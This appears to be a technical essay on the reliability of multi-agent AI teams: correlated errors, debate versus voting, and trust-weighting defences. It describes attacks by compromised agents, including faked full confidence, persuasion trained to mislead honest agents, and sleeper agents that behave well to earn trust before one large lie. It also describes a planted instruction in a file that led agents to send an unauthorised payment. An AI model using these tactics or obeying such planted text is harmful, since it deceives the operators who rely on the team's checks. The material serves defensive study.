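| Members | Independent mistakes, no saboteur | Independent mistakes, one saboteur | Some shared mistakes, no saboteur | Some shared mistakes, one saboteur |
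|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.6% | 64.0% | 86.9% | 71.1% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 81.9% | 89.0% | 84.3% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 90.1% | 89.6% | 88.1% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 98.8% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Adding honest members cannot raise the vote's accuracy above 90 per cent, because they all vote for the same wrong answer on the other 10 per cent of questions. These shared mistakes do far more harm than the saboteur in a large team, but in a team of three they make the saboteur less effective. It wins whenever either honest member is wrong, which happens on fewer questions when their mistakes coincide.

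Engineers met this problem long before language models, in N-version programming, where several people write the same program separately and the versions vote on each output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million random test cases and compared their results with those of a trusted 28th program.

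Six of the programs never failed, and the others were right on more than 99 per cent of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed at once. About half the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all turned up at both universities, so studying at the same university can't explain them. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, leading programmers who have never met to make mistakes in the same places.

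Knight and Leveson had tested a single application, and they concluded only that voting among programs may be less reliable than the independence formula predicts, not that it is useless. Advocates of the method still attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The question is practical again because language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out.

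Language models share mistakes too. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. No vote among those models could have scored above about 98.7 per cent. The models and that figure are now dated, but more recent work still finds shared mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models judged 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected.

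Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of votes,

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.18. In other words, the average of the nine verdicts is about as noisy as the average of two independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, since the formula never rises above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

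### Mixing model families

The usual advice is to build the team from different models. An input that fools one model may not fool the others, and when the models do err, they are more likely to disagree, which makes the error visible. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, asked seven models from seven providers to judge separately whether solutions to programming problems were correct. The majority was wrong on 24 of the 291 solutions that Shu could follow through the whole experiment. At least one judge dissented in 16 of those cases, so a user who checked every split vote would have caught two thirds of the majority's errors.

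But models from different suppliers can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that were both wrong on about 22 per cent of questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. They also found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, which makes it harder to assemble a diverse team from the best models available. A designer learns more by comparing candidate models' errors on the team's own tasks than by counting suppliers.

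Mixing model families can also make the votes less accurate. Suppose one model is right 80 per cent of the time, two models from other families are each right 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote of the three is right 74.4 per cent of the time, so the team would do better to ask the strong model alone.

Using more suppliers also raises the chance that at least one of them delivers a compromised model. If the risk is 2 per cent for each supplier, a team with three suppliers has a 5.9 per cent chance of containing at least one compromised member. Using several suppliers is usually still the better choice, because a team with a single supplier has a 2 per cent chance that all its members are compromised at once.

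Majority voting can overrule a lone agent that is right. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three agents from different vendors debated 1,754 questions. They ended in a two-to-one split on 39.1 per cent of the questions, and the dissenter was right in about a quarter of those splits. Majority voting scored 74.3 per cent, while a perfect rule for when to side with the dissenter would have scored 84.3 per cent.

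He and colleagues trained a small statistical classifier to make that choice, and 81.2 per cent of its reversals were correct, whereas a language model acting as arbiter lowered the team's accuracy. The classifier's inputs include whether the dissenter stuck to its position and brought new evidence, both of which a competent saboteur would do. The researchers trained it on debates among honest agents, so its record isn't evidence that it would resist a saboteur trying to exploit it.

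### Debate against a plain vote

In a debate, agents read one another's answers and revise their own before the team decides. Testing whether this helps requires a comparison with a vote among agents that had the same information but never talked. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with teams of three agents running on the same model. One, two or all three agents first read a short passage containing a false claim relevant to the question. These agents are honest but misinformed, and they argue for a wrong answer much as a saboteur would.

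With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote. On questions of moral judgement, it was 7 to 12 percentage points worse for all three models tested. In the vote, the other two agents outvoted the misinformed one, but in debate it could persuade them.

With two or three misinformed agents, the result reversed, and debate beat the vote by up to 24 points. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the three models, gained from debate in only some of these cases. A vote can't correct a wrong answer that already has a majority, but in a debate an informed agent can sometimes persuade the others. Even when all the agents had read the false passage, they recovered part of the loss through discussion.

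Agents that disagreed with the misinformed agent were no more likely to adopt its answer than any other dissenter's. It did damage because it dissented more often and because of when it spoke. Its answer was accepted in 24 to 62 per cent of cases when it spoke last, but in at most 17 per cent when it spoke first. In some debates, the last speaker's answer became the team's answer, so a misinformed agent that spoke last determined the result.

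Debate also used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per question, compared with 900 to 4,800 for the vote. Becker and colleagues chose passages that two language models had confirmed to be misleading, so ordinary misinformation would probably do less harm than these passages did.

### What discussion does to disagreement

Shu's seven judges then discussed their verdicts over three rounds. In each round, every judge read the others' latest verdicts and short extracts of their reasoning, then judged again. After one round, the share of unanimous verdicts had risen from 39.5 to 95.2 per cent, but accuracy had risen only from 91.8 to 92.4 per cent. By the third round, the panel was wrong on 22 solutions and unanimous on all of them, so split votes, which had marked most of its errors before the discussion, no longer marked any.

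In Shu's control, judges who reconsidered their verdicts without seeing anyone else's produced 79.6 per cent of the same rise in unanimity, so peer pressure alone does not explain it. The other verdicts mainly determined the direction of change. In the real discussion, 96.3 per cent of changes went towards the majority shown, as did 89.5 per cent when Shu showed judges random verdicts with stock justifications. The judges differed widely in how often they changed their verdicts. In the first round, GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7 per cent of its verdicts and Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed 26.1 per cent.

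No judge on this panel was compromised, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about sabotage. It suggests that a team should record its votes before any discussion or second look, because afterwards a wrong verdict looks exactly like a right one. The figures also overrepresent easy cases, because Shu had to drop any solution for which a judge's reply was unreadable, and this happened much more often when the panel was divided.

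Other experiments suggest that communication itself causes more of the problem. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model either debate or reflect alone for the same number of rounds. Debate improved on the initial majority vote by at most about one percentage point, but it ended in unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than reflection did.

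Batra and colleagues also interrupted agents after they had read the others' messages but before they wrote any reasoning. Among Qwen3.5-9B agents that went on to change their answer, 65.4 per cent had already settled on the new answer, compared with 22.3 per cent in the reflection group. The reasoning that those already-settled agents then wrote was at least partly a justification of a choice they had already made.

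Conformity is also a problem in larger groups. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested teams of ten copies of the same small model and found that debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as solitary self-correction, with equal or lower accuracy. The agents conformed heavily even when each saw only two of the others' answers. In the worst case, at least one agent had the right answer on 32.3 per cent more of the questions than the team's vote got right. The models had only seven or eight billion parameters, and stronger ones may conform less.

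### Attackers that argue

*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that honest agents were surprisingly hard to sway, although such ready conformity suggests that one determined liar could mislead a whole team. In the test, five GPT-4o agents answered a question, read one another's responses and revised once. An orchestrator then read the final responses and chose the team's answer. Liu and colleagues instructed some of the agents to argue for a wrong answer, and counted the questions that the team normally got right but now got wrong.

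One bad agent spoiled 7.6 per cent of these questions when it chose its own wrong answer and 14.8 per cent when it was given one. Three agents pushing the same wrong answer spoiled 28.3 per cent. At most 3.26 per cent of the honest agents that began with the right answer switched to a wrong one. The samples are small, with only 53 or 54 questions each, so the gap between 7.6 and 14.8 per cent is four questions.

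With three of five agents supporting the same wrong answer, a plain vote would have failed every time. The orchestrator did much better because it compared the evidence and could choose the minority's answer. But this makes the system depend on the orchestrator's decision, and when Liu and colleagues corrupted the orchestrator instead, the attack succeeded on every question.

Honest agents can also abandon a correct answer without accepting the false one. In one run, the agents were asked which film ranks first at the worldwide box office. Both honest agents began with the right answer, *Avatar*, but changed their answers to "inconclusive" and "ambiguous" after reading three reports in favour of *Avengers: Endgame*. The orchestrator followed the three reports and chose *Endgame*.

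Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, found far more damage from a single attacker. Three honest agents and one insider debated multiple-choice questions over three rounds. The honest agents normally answered 68.9 per cent correctly, but only 25.4 per cent against an insider that had learned from practice how to persuade them. Ju and colleagues counted only the honest agents' answers, so the whole loss came from persuasion rather than from the insider's own vote.

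The insider was also hard to catch; a language model that searched the transcripts for it found it in 13.0 per cent of debates. Three defences that filter messages left accuracy between 32 and 46 per cent. The only defence that worked was training the honest agents on recorded attacks and rewarding them for keeping the answers they gave when nobody was attacking. Their accuracy under attack rose to 68.8 per cent, and they also resisted a persuader that was not in their training. Ju and colleagues did not let the insider learn to get round this defence, so its lasting value is unknown.

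### Why the results differ

The bad agent's skill accounts for much of the gap between these two studies. When Ju and colleagues used an insider without the special training or planning, the honest agents' accuracy fell only to 61.0 per cent. That is a loss of about 11 per cent of the right answers, within MADBench's range for one attacker. The losses aren't exactly comparable, because MADBench scores the team's decision and Ju and colleagues score the honest agents, but they are broadly similar when the bad agent merely follows an instruction to mislead.

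The model the honest agents run on also matters. In MADBench, where attackers and honest agents ran on the same model, three colluding agents spoiled 28.3 per cent of answers with GPT-4o, 6.9 per cent with GPT-5 and 3.3 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. The newer models therefore improved more at resisting deception than at deceiving. Ju and colleagues' honest agents ran on a model with nine billion parameters, and one of them had instructions to be suggestible. But the newer models faced only attackers that had been prompted, so their results don't show how well they would resist an attacker trained to persuade.

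The tasks differed too. Many of MADBench's questions came with documents that agents could search, so an honest agent could check a claim against a source. Ju and colleagues' agents had only the arguments, and it can be hard to find the error in a false derivation without redoing the problem. Discussion length seems a less likely explanation, because Liu and colleagues got roughly the same results with one, two and three rounds.

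A designer can't count on attackers being unskilled, which is a reason to have members vote before anyone speaks. Even a very persuasive member then has only its own ballot, which limits the damage to 6.6 points in the team of seven with independent mistakes.

The drawback is that the team loses the benefit Becker and colleagues found when most members start out wrong. One compromise is to accept clear majorities at once and reopen only narrow ones. A lone bad member can always prevent a unanimous vote, so reopening every split vote would let it force a discussion whenever it liked.

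### When there is nothing to count

A vote requires answers that can match, such as a number, a letter or a yes. Some complicated work qualifies, including Knight and Leveson's programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, because a voter needs to compare only the programs' outputs. Two market reports or research plans will never match, so one agent usually has to read the contributions and write the final version.

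Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, studied this arrangement in a mixture of agents. Three agents answer a request, three more read those answers and write their own, and a seventh, the aggregator, turns these into the final response. On 805 open-ended requests, a language-model grader preferred the team's response to a reference model's 49.2 per cent of the time. When one agent in the second group argued for the opposite conclusion, with permission to invent evidence, the rate fell to 37.9 per cent. The aggregator alone scored 38.1 per cent, so one bad member cancelled the contribution of the other five.

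Wolf and colleagues also gave the team questions about a long text that the aggregator couldn't see. When all the other agents could read the whole text, one deceptive agent cut accuracy from 97.4 to 87.8 per cent. When each agent could read only its own part, accuracy fell from 92.8 to 44.3 per cent. The second test used a different aggregator, so the division of the text may not explain the whole difference. The division should still matter, because an agent that hasn't read a passage can't contradict a lie about it.

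In these tests the honest agents knew the right answer and only had to argue for it, so the scores measure how well the aggregator weighs arguments. Deception lowered the scores further than missing information alone would have. When Wolf and colleagues removed the deceptive agent's contribution, accuracy rose by 15 to 45 points, even though its part of the text was lost too.

Instead of voting, they grouped the three contributions that reach the aggregator into two clusters by similarity of meaning and discarded the smaller cluster. This brought accuracy on the divided text back up from 44 to 82 per cent and the score on open-ended requests back to 50.2. With three contributions, however, the smaller cluster always contains one, so the method discards an honest contribution when nobody is lying. It also depends on lies looking different from honest disagreement, which they did not in Xu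 and colleagues' tests with free text.

Agents that act, rather than just answer, pose a further difficulty because they can agree on the right action and also agree on an extra one. In one MADBench task, a team had to update a customer's address. The file with the new address contained a planted instruction to read an unrelated bill, which included a request for a payment of 98.70. At first only two of the five agents recommended paying it. After one round of debate all five did, and the orchestrator sent the money. A single agent that read the same bill updated the address without making the payment.

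## How should members decide whom to trust?

Members should base trust on evidence that the member being judged cannot supply or stage, and they should not let a record of small successes decide a large question. A trust weight, the number that sets how much one member's contribution counts, can be based on evidence such as the member's own word, another member's reading of its answer, its past mistakes, reference data, physical measurements and a deposit it stands to lose. A bad member can fake most of these, but some are much harder to fake than others.

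### The member's own word

The easiest evidence to collect is a member's own statement of how sure it is. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, used such statements in a voting procedure called CP-WBFT (confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance). Each language-model agent attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to its answer, then adopts the answer of a more confident neighbour. The team then picks the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties.

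Averaging the confidence that members report for each answer lets one liar outrank any number of honest members. Suppose six agents have the right answer and report a confidence of 0.95, while a seventh gives a wrong answer and reports 1.0. If all seven hear one another, the six adopt the wrong answer at once. Even if they didn't, the wrong answer would win with an average confidence of 1.0 against 0.95.

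Zheng and colleagues also tried judging answers from the activations inside each agent's language model (the numbers its layers compute as it writes) instead of asking the agent how sure it is. They averaged the activations over each answer and fed them to a small classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. It classified 84 to 95 per cent of test answers correctly. An agent can't change this reading by claiming to be sure, but the team's operator needs access to the internals of every agent's model. An outsider who runs a member on their own computer could send false activations as easily as a false confidence score.

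Zheng and colleagues report that CP-WBFT works with six Byzantine agents out of seven, far more than the two liars that the 3f + 1 theorem allows in a team that size. But those six agents ran on a weaker model and tried to answer correctly, so they were not liars. In the mathematics test with reported confidence, the seven agents in the fully connected team averaged 70 per cent before they communicated, so most of the "Byzantine" agents' answers must have been right. Each task had only ten problems, chosen because strong models did well on them and weak ones did not. On ten questions about handling safe and unsafe requests, a fully connected team using reported confidence got three right and another team using the classifier got all ten, but the teams ran on different models, so the method may not explain the whole gap. These tests show that confidence can help find a competent agent among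 weaker ones, which is a different problem from finding a liar.

### The receiver's judgement

Lee and colleagues removed the self-reported number in a procedure called Self-Anchored Consensus. Each agent judges the answers it receives with its own model:

1. It answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours.
3. It scores each neighbour's answer.
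4. Among the answers that score lower than its own, it discards the f lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than f.
5. It reads the remaining answers with their scores, revises its own answer and scores the new version.

The agents repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds. If at most f of a reliable agent's neighbours are unreliable, every answer the agent keeps will score at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. This guarantee concerns scores, so its value depends on how well the agent can recognise a right answer.

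The table compares the two procedures in fully connected teams of seven. Each team had four strong honest agents. The other three were two weak honest agents and one adversary in the first three tests, and three adversaries in the last.

| Test | Strong agents before discussion | Honest majority after CP-WBFT | Honest majority after Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (100 problems) | 81% | 49% | 78% |
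| Commonsense (30 questions) | 83–85% | 17% | 83% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 74–78% | 0% | 77% |
| HMMT-25 (mathematics) | 100% | 10% | 93% |

The adversary targeted CP-WBFT's weak point by falsely reporting full confidence, a number that Self-Anchored Consensus never uses. The comparison therefore shows that relying on self-reported confidence is dangerous, but it is much weaker evidence that Self-Anchored Consensus would survive an attacker who studied it. Such an attacker would write wrong answers that other models score highly. The insider that Ju and colleagues trained to persuade did something similar. Lee and colleagues did not test such an attacker.

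The 78 per cent on MATH is also close to the 81 per cent that the strong agents averaged alone. Discussion raised the weak agents' score from 26 to 34 per cent and slightly lowered that of the strong agents. In the HMMT-25 test, which used GPT-5.6-sol, the strong agents solved every problem before discussion and 93 per cent afterwards. Self-Anchored Consensus mostly kept good agents from being misled, but a team of strong agents could have avoided that danger by voting without discussion.

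Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure can also fail when an overconfident agent gives low scores to correct answers from reliable neighbours, discards those answers and remains wrong.

### A record of mistakes

If a team learns the right answers after it has voted, it can weight its members' votes by their past accuracy. The standard method is Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm. Every member starts with a weight of 1, and the team chooses the yes-or-no answer with more total weight. After learning the right answer, the team halves the weight of every member that was wrong.

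A short argument limits how often the team can err. Whenever the team is wrong, the members that voted for the wrong answer hold at least half the total weight. Halving their weights removes at least a quarter of the total. After M team mistakes, n members therefore have a total weight of at most n · (3/4)^M. A member that has made m mistakes has a weight of (1/2)^m, which can't exceed the total:

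(1/2)^m ≤ n · (3/4)^M.

Taking logarithms gives

M ≤ (m + log₂ n) / log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.41 · (m + log₂ n).

For a team of seven, log₂ n is 2.81, so the limits are:

| Mistakes by the best member | Most mistakes the team can make |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 30 |
| 100 | 247 |

The argument assumes nothing about the other six members, who may all be compromised, work together and know everyone's weight. The method checks each member's answers against the true ones. Rules that compare members only with one another can't offer this protection, because a bad majority can make the honest members look like outliers.

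A compromised member has to do good work to build a good record. This is a serious obstacle for an attacker who wants to spoil every answer, but not for one who wants to influence only a single decision.

### Test questions

Teams often don't learn whether their answers were right, so Abedini and colleagues had the system's owner mix in questions with known answers. The owner keeps a trust score for each agent, based on the answers the agent gives before seeing anyone else's. Agents can't change these scores, and the owner attaches the sender's score to every message. Recipients are instructed to rank their peers by trust and follow the trusted ones, even against a simple majority.

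The researchers tested three ways of setting the scores:

- In the warm-up defence, the agents answer ten test questions. Each agent's score is the square of its accuracy, so 80 per cent accuracy gives 0.64. The scores then stay fixed.
- With occasional updates, every score starts at 0.5. The owner checks a random 20 per cent of the questions and adjusts the scores a little each time.
- The combined defence starts with the warm-up and continues with occasional updates.

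They tested these defences against an attacker that argued for wrong answers from the start and against a patient one that answered the warm-up questions correctly. The table gives the percentage of cases in which honest agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one, averaged over the attacker's positions in the network and two sets of questions.

| Model | No trust scores | Warm-up | Occasional updates | Warm-up, patient attacker | Combined, patient attacker |
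|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49 | 21 | 35 | 78 | 36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 22 | 3 | 5 | 61 | 8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 19 | 2 | 2 | 83 | 35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9 | 2 | 2 | 95 | 15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10 | 5 | 16 | 46 | 17 |

The warm-up worked against the impatient attacker for every model, but it was far worse than no defence against the patient one. The instructions told honest agents to defer to trusted peers, and the patient attacker had earned their trust. The patient attacker's success rate rose from 9 to 95 per cent with GPT-OSS-120B.

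Occasional updates repaired much of the damage, but for three of the five models the patient attacker still did better than an attacker facing no trust scores. The test also favoured the updates, because the attacker lied on every question after the warm-up, giving the owner many chances to catch it. A member that lies only once has an 80 per cent chance of escaping if the owner checks one question in five at random.

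The patient attacker knew which questions belonged to the warm-up, a condition Abedini and colleagues call the worst case. Hiding the test questions among real ones makes deception harder, but it doesn't stop an attacker that targets only one kind of decision and answers everything else correctly. Abedini and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it.

### Scores that fall faster than they rise

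Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, designed a defence specifically for sleeper agents, which behave well until a trigger appears. It judges every message and keeps a score for each agent,

T = α / (α + β),

where α grows with each safe action and β with each unsafe one. An unsafe action adds Ψ times as much to β as a safe one adds to α, with Ψ much larger than 1. When T falls below 0.3, the system cuts the agent off and starts a clean copy with the same role but without the old one's memory.

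A small language model screens each message first. If it flags the message as doubtful or harmful, a jury of trusted agents with relevant expertise votes on whether to block it. The weight of each vote is the juror's trust score times its self-reported confidence. A lying juror can exaggerate its confidence, but it gains less than under CP-WBFT because the weighted votes are summed. For example, if three jurors are equally trusted and the two honest ones report a confidence of 0.6, a liar reporting 1.0 has 45 per cent of the total weight and loses to them.

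Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on programming teams in four agent frameworks with five models, using five ordinary tasks for every attack. It blocked 92.4 per cent of attacks, not counting those that the models refused on their own. With trust scores held fixed, it still blocked about 80 per cent, so most of the blocking came from inspecting individual messages.

A stricter policy that isolated an agent after a single failed check blocked 94.8 per cent of attacks, slightly more than DynaTrust, but it flagged 15.3 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 2.2 per cent for DynaTrust. Teams completed 85.4 per cent of ordinary tasks without a defence, 84.9 per cent with DynaTrust and 66.5 per cent under the stricter policy. Language models occasionally make mistakes without being compromised, and the small gain in security probably doesn't justify the work lost by isolating an agent after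 one mistake.

The formula's weakness is that an agent with a long safe record can take many unsafe actions before its score falls too low. Suppose Ψ is 10 and each safe action adds 1 to α. An agent's score then falls below 0.3 on its fifth unsafe action if it has 20 safe ones behind it, but only on its 24th if it has 100. Li and colleagues describe a 100-turn run in which a sleeper agent's score dropped at attacks on turns 7 and 34 and recovered in between. The system removed the agent only at turn 69.

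Replacing a compromised agent with a clean copy helps if the corruption was in the agent's memory. If the corruption is in the model's weights, a copy that runs on the same model has it too.

### Data that the team already trusts

A server that trains a shared model can obtain its own evidence by doing a little of the work itself. In *FLTrust* (2020), the server collects a small clean set of training examples, about 100, and uses it in every round to compute an update g₀. The server then compares each client's update g_i with its own. A client's trust score is

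TS_i = max(0, cos(g_i, g₀)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two updates. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The server stretches or shrinks every update to the length of g₀ and takes the weighted average

g = Σ_i TS_i · (‖g₀‖ / ‖g_i‖) · g_i / Σ_i TS_i.

Suppose the server's update is (1, 0), two honest clients send (3, 4) and (4, −3), and a malicious client sends (−100, 0). The honest clients get scores of 0.6 and 0.8, and their updates are shortened to (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The malicious client gets a score of 0 because its update points in the opposite direction to the server's. The average weighted by these scores is about (0.71, 0), so the model moves in the same direction as the update the server computed from its own data.

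A malicious client can still push the model sideways, at right angles to the server's update g₀. If the client's update is at an angle φ to g₀, the sideways push is cos φ · sin φ times the length of g₀, before division by total trust. This is greatest at 45 degrees, where it is half the length of g₀. With nine honest clients whose scores average 0.8, one malicious client at 45 degrees moves the result sideways by about 6 per cent of the length of g₀. Sending a longer update doesn't increase the push, but repeating the push every round may increase its total effect.

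This rule can survive a malicious majority, unlike robust aggregation rules that use the middle of the updates, because its standard of comparison doesn't come from the clients. The paper proves that the trained model stays within a bounded distance of the best model for any number of malicious clients, if the loss is bowl-shaped and the server's examples come from the same distribution as the clients' data. The remaining error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples the server holds.

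In tests on handwritten digits, *FLTrust* kept the error rate close to that of plain averaging with no attack, even when up to 90 per cent of clients used existing attacks. Against an attacker that knew the rule and everyone's updates, it withstood about 40 per cent malicious clients or more, depending on the dataset. The clients' updates still improved the joint model, which had an error rate of 5 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for a model that the server trained on its 100 examples alone.

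The best way to defeat the rule is to corrupt the server's examples, which the paper acknowledges may work. Honest examples can also weaken the rule if they are lopsided. In a test with ten digits, where 20 per cent of clients were malicious and used an attack designed for this rule, the error was 6 per cent when the server's examples covered all digits equally. It rose to 13 per cent when 60 per cent of the examples showed one digit, and to 90 per cent, no better than guessing, when 80 per cent did.

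### Physical evidence

Robots and sensors can sometimes check a neighbour without relying on anyone's data. For example, they can measure the direction a radio message comes from. If five supposed robots all transmit from the same spot, they are probably one robot using four false identities, which engineers call a Sybil attack.

Yemini, Nedić and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems*, worked out what such evidence is worth. Every message from neighbour j gives member i an observation α_ij between 0 and 1. Values above one half suggest an honest sender and values below it a malicious one, but any single observation may mislead. Member i adds them up,

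β_ij(t) = Σ_k (α_ij(k) − ½),

where k runs over the observations up to time t. It then averages only with neighbours whose total is zero or more.

If honest neighbours average 0.7 and malicious ones 0.3, each observation moves the total by 0.2 in the right direction on average. The chance of misjudging a neighbour after N observations is at most e^(−2N · 0.2²), which is 1.8 per cent for 50 observations and 0.03 per cent for 100.

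A malicious majority doesn't defeat this method, because each judgement depends on a measurement and not on how many members agree. Suppose three honest robots share a fully connected network with ten malicious ones. After 100 observations of each neighbour, the chance that any of the honest robots' 36 judgements is wrong is at most 1.2 per cent. With 100 malicious robots, the limit rises to 10 per cent, but 50 more observations of each neighbour reduce it to 0.2 per cent. The limit grows roughly in proportion to the number of attackers and falls exponentially with the number of observations.

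Yemini and colleagues prove that honest members eventually classify all their neighbours correctly and reach agreement if they form a connected network among themselves. False values can still enter the average before then and leave a lasting error. Members can reduce this error by collecting observations for a while before they start averaging, and the error falls exponentially with the length of the wait.

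An attacker can fake the evidence only by changing something physical, such as where its signals come from. The evidence helps only if it is relevant to the lie, so a captured robot that transmits from its own position under its own name passes the identity test even if it reports a false temperature. The proof also assumes that observations are independent and that a malicious neighbour's average stays constant, and this second assumption means it doesn't cover a member that turns malicious partway through.

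### Deposits

Another approach requires members to put down a deposit before they can influence the group. In a 2023 paper, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo used a token economy in a robot swarm whose members jointly estimated a feature of their surroundings. Each robot paid a deposit in digital tokens, recorded on a shared ledger, to submit a reading. Robots whose readings fitted the group's estimate got their deposits back, plus a share of what the others had lost. Robots that kept sending false readings ran out of tokens and could no longer take part.

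This doesn't require anyone to know the true value, because the group's estimate is used instead. A bad majority could therefore collect the honest robots' deposits. A lone attacker can keep its tokens by staying close to the estimate, where it does little harm, or spend them all on one lie.

### Honest on small tasks, false on a large one

Suppose a team of seven uses the weighted majority algorithm to approve or reject 20 payments of £100 and then one of £1 million. Each member starts with a weight of 1, which is halved after every mistake. The compromised member answers the first 20 correctly and keeps its weight of 1. The six honest members are each right 80 per cent of the time, so each makes four mistakes and falls to a weight of 1/16. Their combined weight is 0.375, so the compromised member has 73 per cent of the vote and decides the £1 million payment alone.

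The compromised member keeps control even after the betrayal. Its weight falls to one half, which is still 57 per cent of the total, so it could approve a second fraudulent payment of the same size. It also still has the best record on the team, with one mistake, while each of the others has made four.

All of this is consistent with the bound, which limits the number of mistakes but not their size, so a £1 million loss counts the same as a £100 loss. A milder penalty only delays the problem. If each mistake reduces a member's weight by 10 per cent instead of 50 per cent, the compromised member has 20 per cent of the vote after 20 payments but 92 per cent after 200.

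A better remedy is to make the penalty depend on the size of the payment, by multiplying a wrong member's weight by (1/2)^s, where s is the payment as a fraction of the largest one. Four mistakes on £100 payments then reduce an honest member's weight by about 0.03 per cent, and the compromised member enters the £1 million vote with one seventh of the total weight, like everyone else. The same kind of argument as before now gives a limit on the team's loss in money, which for seven members is 7.8 times the largest payment plus 2.8 times the loss that the best member's own votes would have caused.

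That limit is still £7.8 million even if one member never makes a mistake. The team also learns almost nothing from small payments about whom to trust with large ones, because honest members' records carry as little weight as the impostor's.

The other rules fare as follows against the same patient member:

| Rule | What good behaviour earns | What limits the large lie |
|---|---|---|
| CP-WBFT (reported confidence) | Nothing | Very little, since the member can claim full confidence |
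| Self-Anchored Consensus | Nothing | Whether the others recognise the answer as wrong |
| Warm-up scores | A permanently high score | The other agents' willingness to overrule it |
| Occasional updates | A high score | A check that may come after the damage |
| DynaTrust | Tolerance for more unsafe actions | The inspection of that one message |
| FLTrust | Nothing | The angle to the server's own update |
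| Physical evidence of identity | Nothing | Nothing, if the member is who it says it is |
| Physical evidence of behaviour | Credit that offsets later bad observations | Whether the lie leaves a physical trace |
| Deposits | Tokens | The size of the deposit |

When trust is based on physical evidence of behaviour, a member can build up a lot of credit. If each honest round adds 0.2 to a member's total and each dishonest one subtracts 0.2, a member that behaves well for 1,000 rounds can then misbehave for another 1,000 before its neighbours stop listening. Forgetting old observations shortens this period but makes honest members more vulnerable to a run of bad luck. A deposit works only if it grows with the task, because ten tokens won't deter a member that can gain 1,000 by misbehaving.

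Self-Anchored Consensus and FLTrust evaluate each contribution afresh, which makes them resistant to a member that behaves well for a long time to earn trust before attacking. However, they also don't use past errors to identify a member that is wrong every day. A team can use members' track records for routine work, where they save effort, and examine the contribution itself when a mistake would be serious.

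### Honest members who lose trust

Trust rules can also reduce the influence of a team's most accurate member when the team has no true answers and treats its own decision as the truth. Suppose six members share the same mistake on one question in ten and the seventh is always right. After 50 questions, the seventh has disagreed with the team five times. If the team halves a member's weight after each disagreement, the seventh member's weight falls to 1/32, while the other six keep their full weight. A saboteur could protect its own weight by voting with the majority until it attacks.

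DynaTrust has a version of this problem because a jury of other agents decides which doubtful actions count against a member. Deposits that depend on agreement have it too. FLTrust relies on the server's data instead of the majority, but if a hospital's patients have a disease missing from those data, its update may be at more than 90 degrees to the server's and get a score of zero.

### Members who start again

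A member with a ruined reputation may leave and return under a new name. False identities do little harm to the weighted majority algorithm if they all join at the start. As long as one member never errs, adding 1,000 false identities to a team of seven raises the limit on the algorithm's mistakes from 6 to 24, because the limit grows only with the logarithm of the team's size. But if an attacker can replace every discredited identity with a new one of weight 1, there is no limit, because each replacement restores the weight the attacker had lost.

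Newcomers should therefore start with little weight, but this penalises honest ones. If six established members have a weight of 1 and a newcomer starts at 0.01, the team may make up to 22 mistakes before a newcomer who is always right can outvote the others, compared with 6 if all seven start with equal weight. DynaTrust instead starts every agent at the highest possible score, which is reasonable only where the operator controls who joins.

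### Where known answers come from

A member's track record has to be based on tasks whose answers somebody can check. An owner can run programs against tests, compare forecasts with what happened, and reuse problems that people have already solved. Such tasks are usually small and routine, and a member that can tell them apart from real work can behave well on them and badly on the real work. An owner can easily plant a £100 invoice with a known error, but staging a convincing test of a £1 million payment is harder. For decisions of that size, checking the payment with the supplier is better protection than a high trust score.

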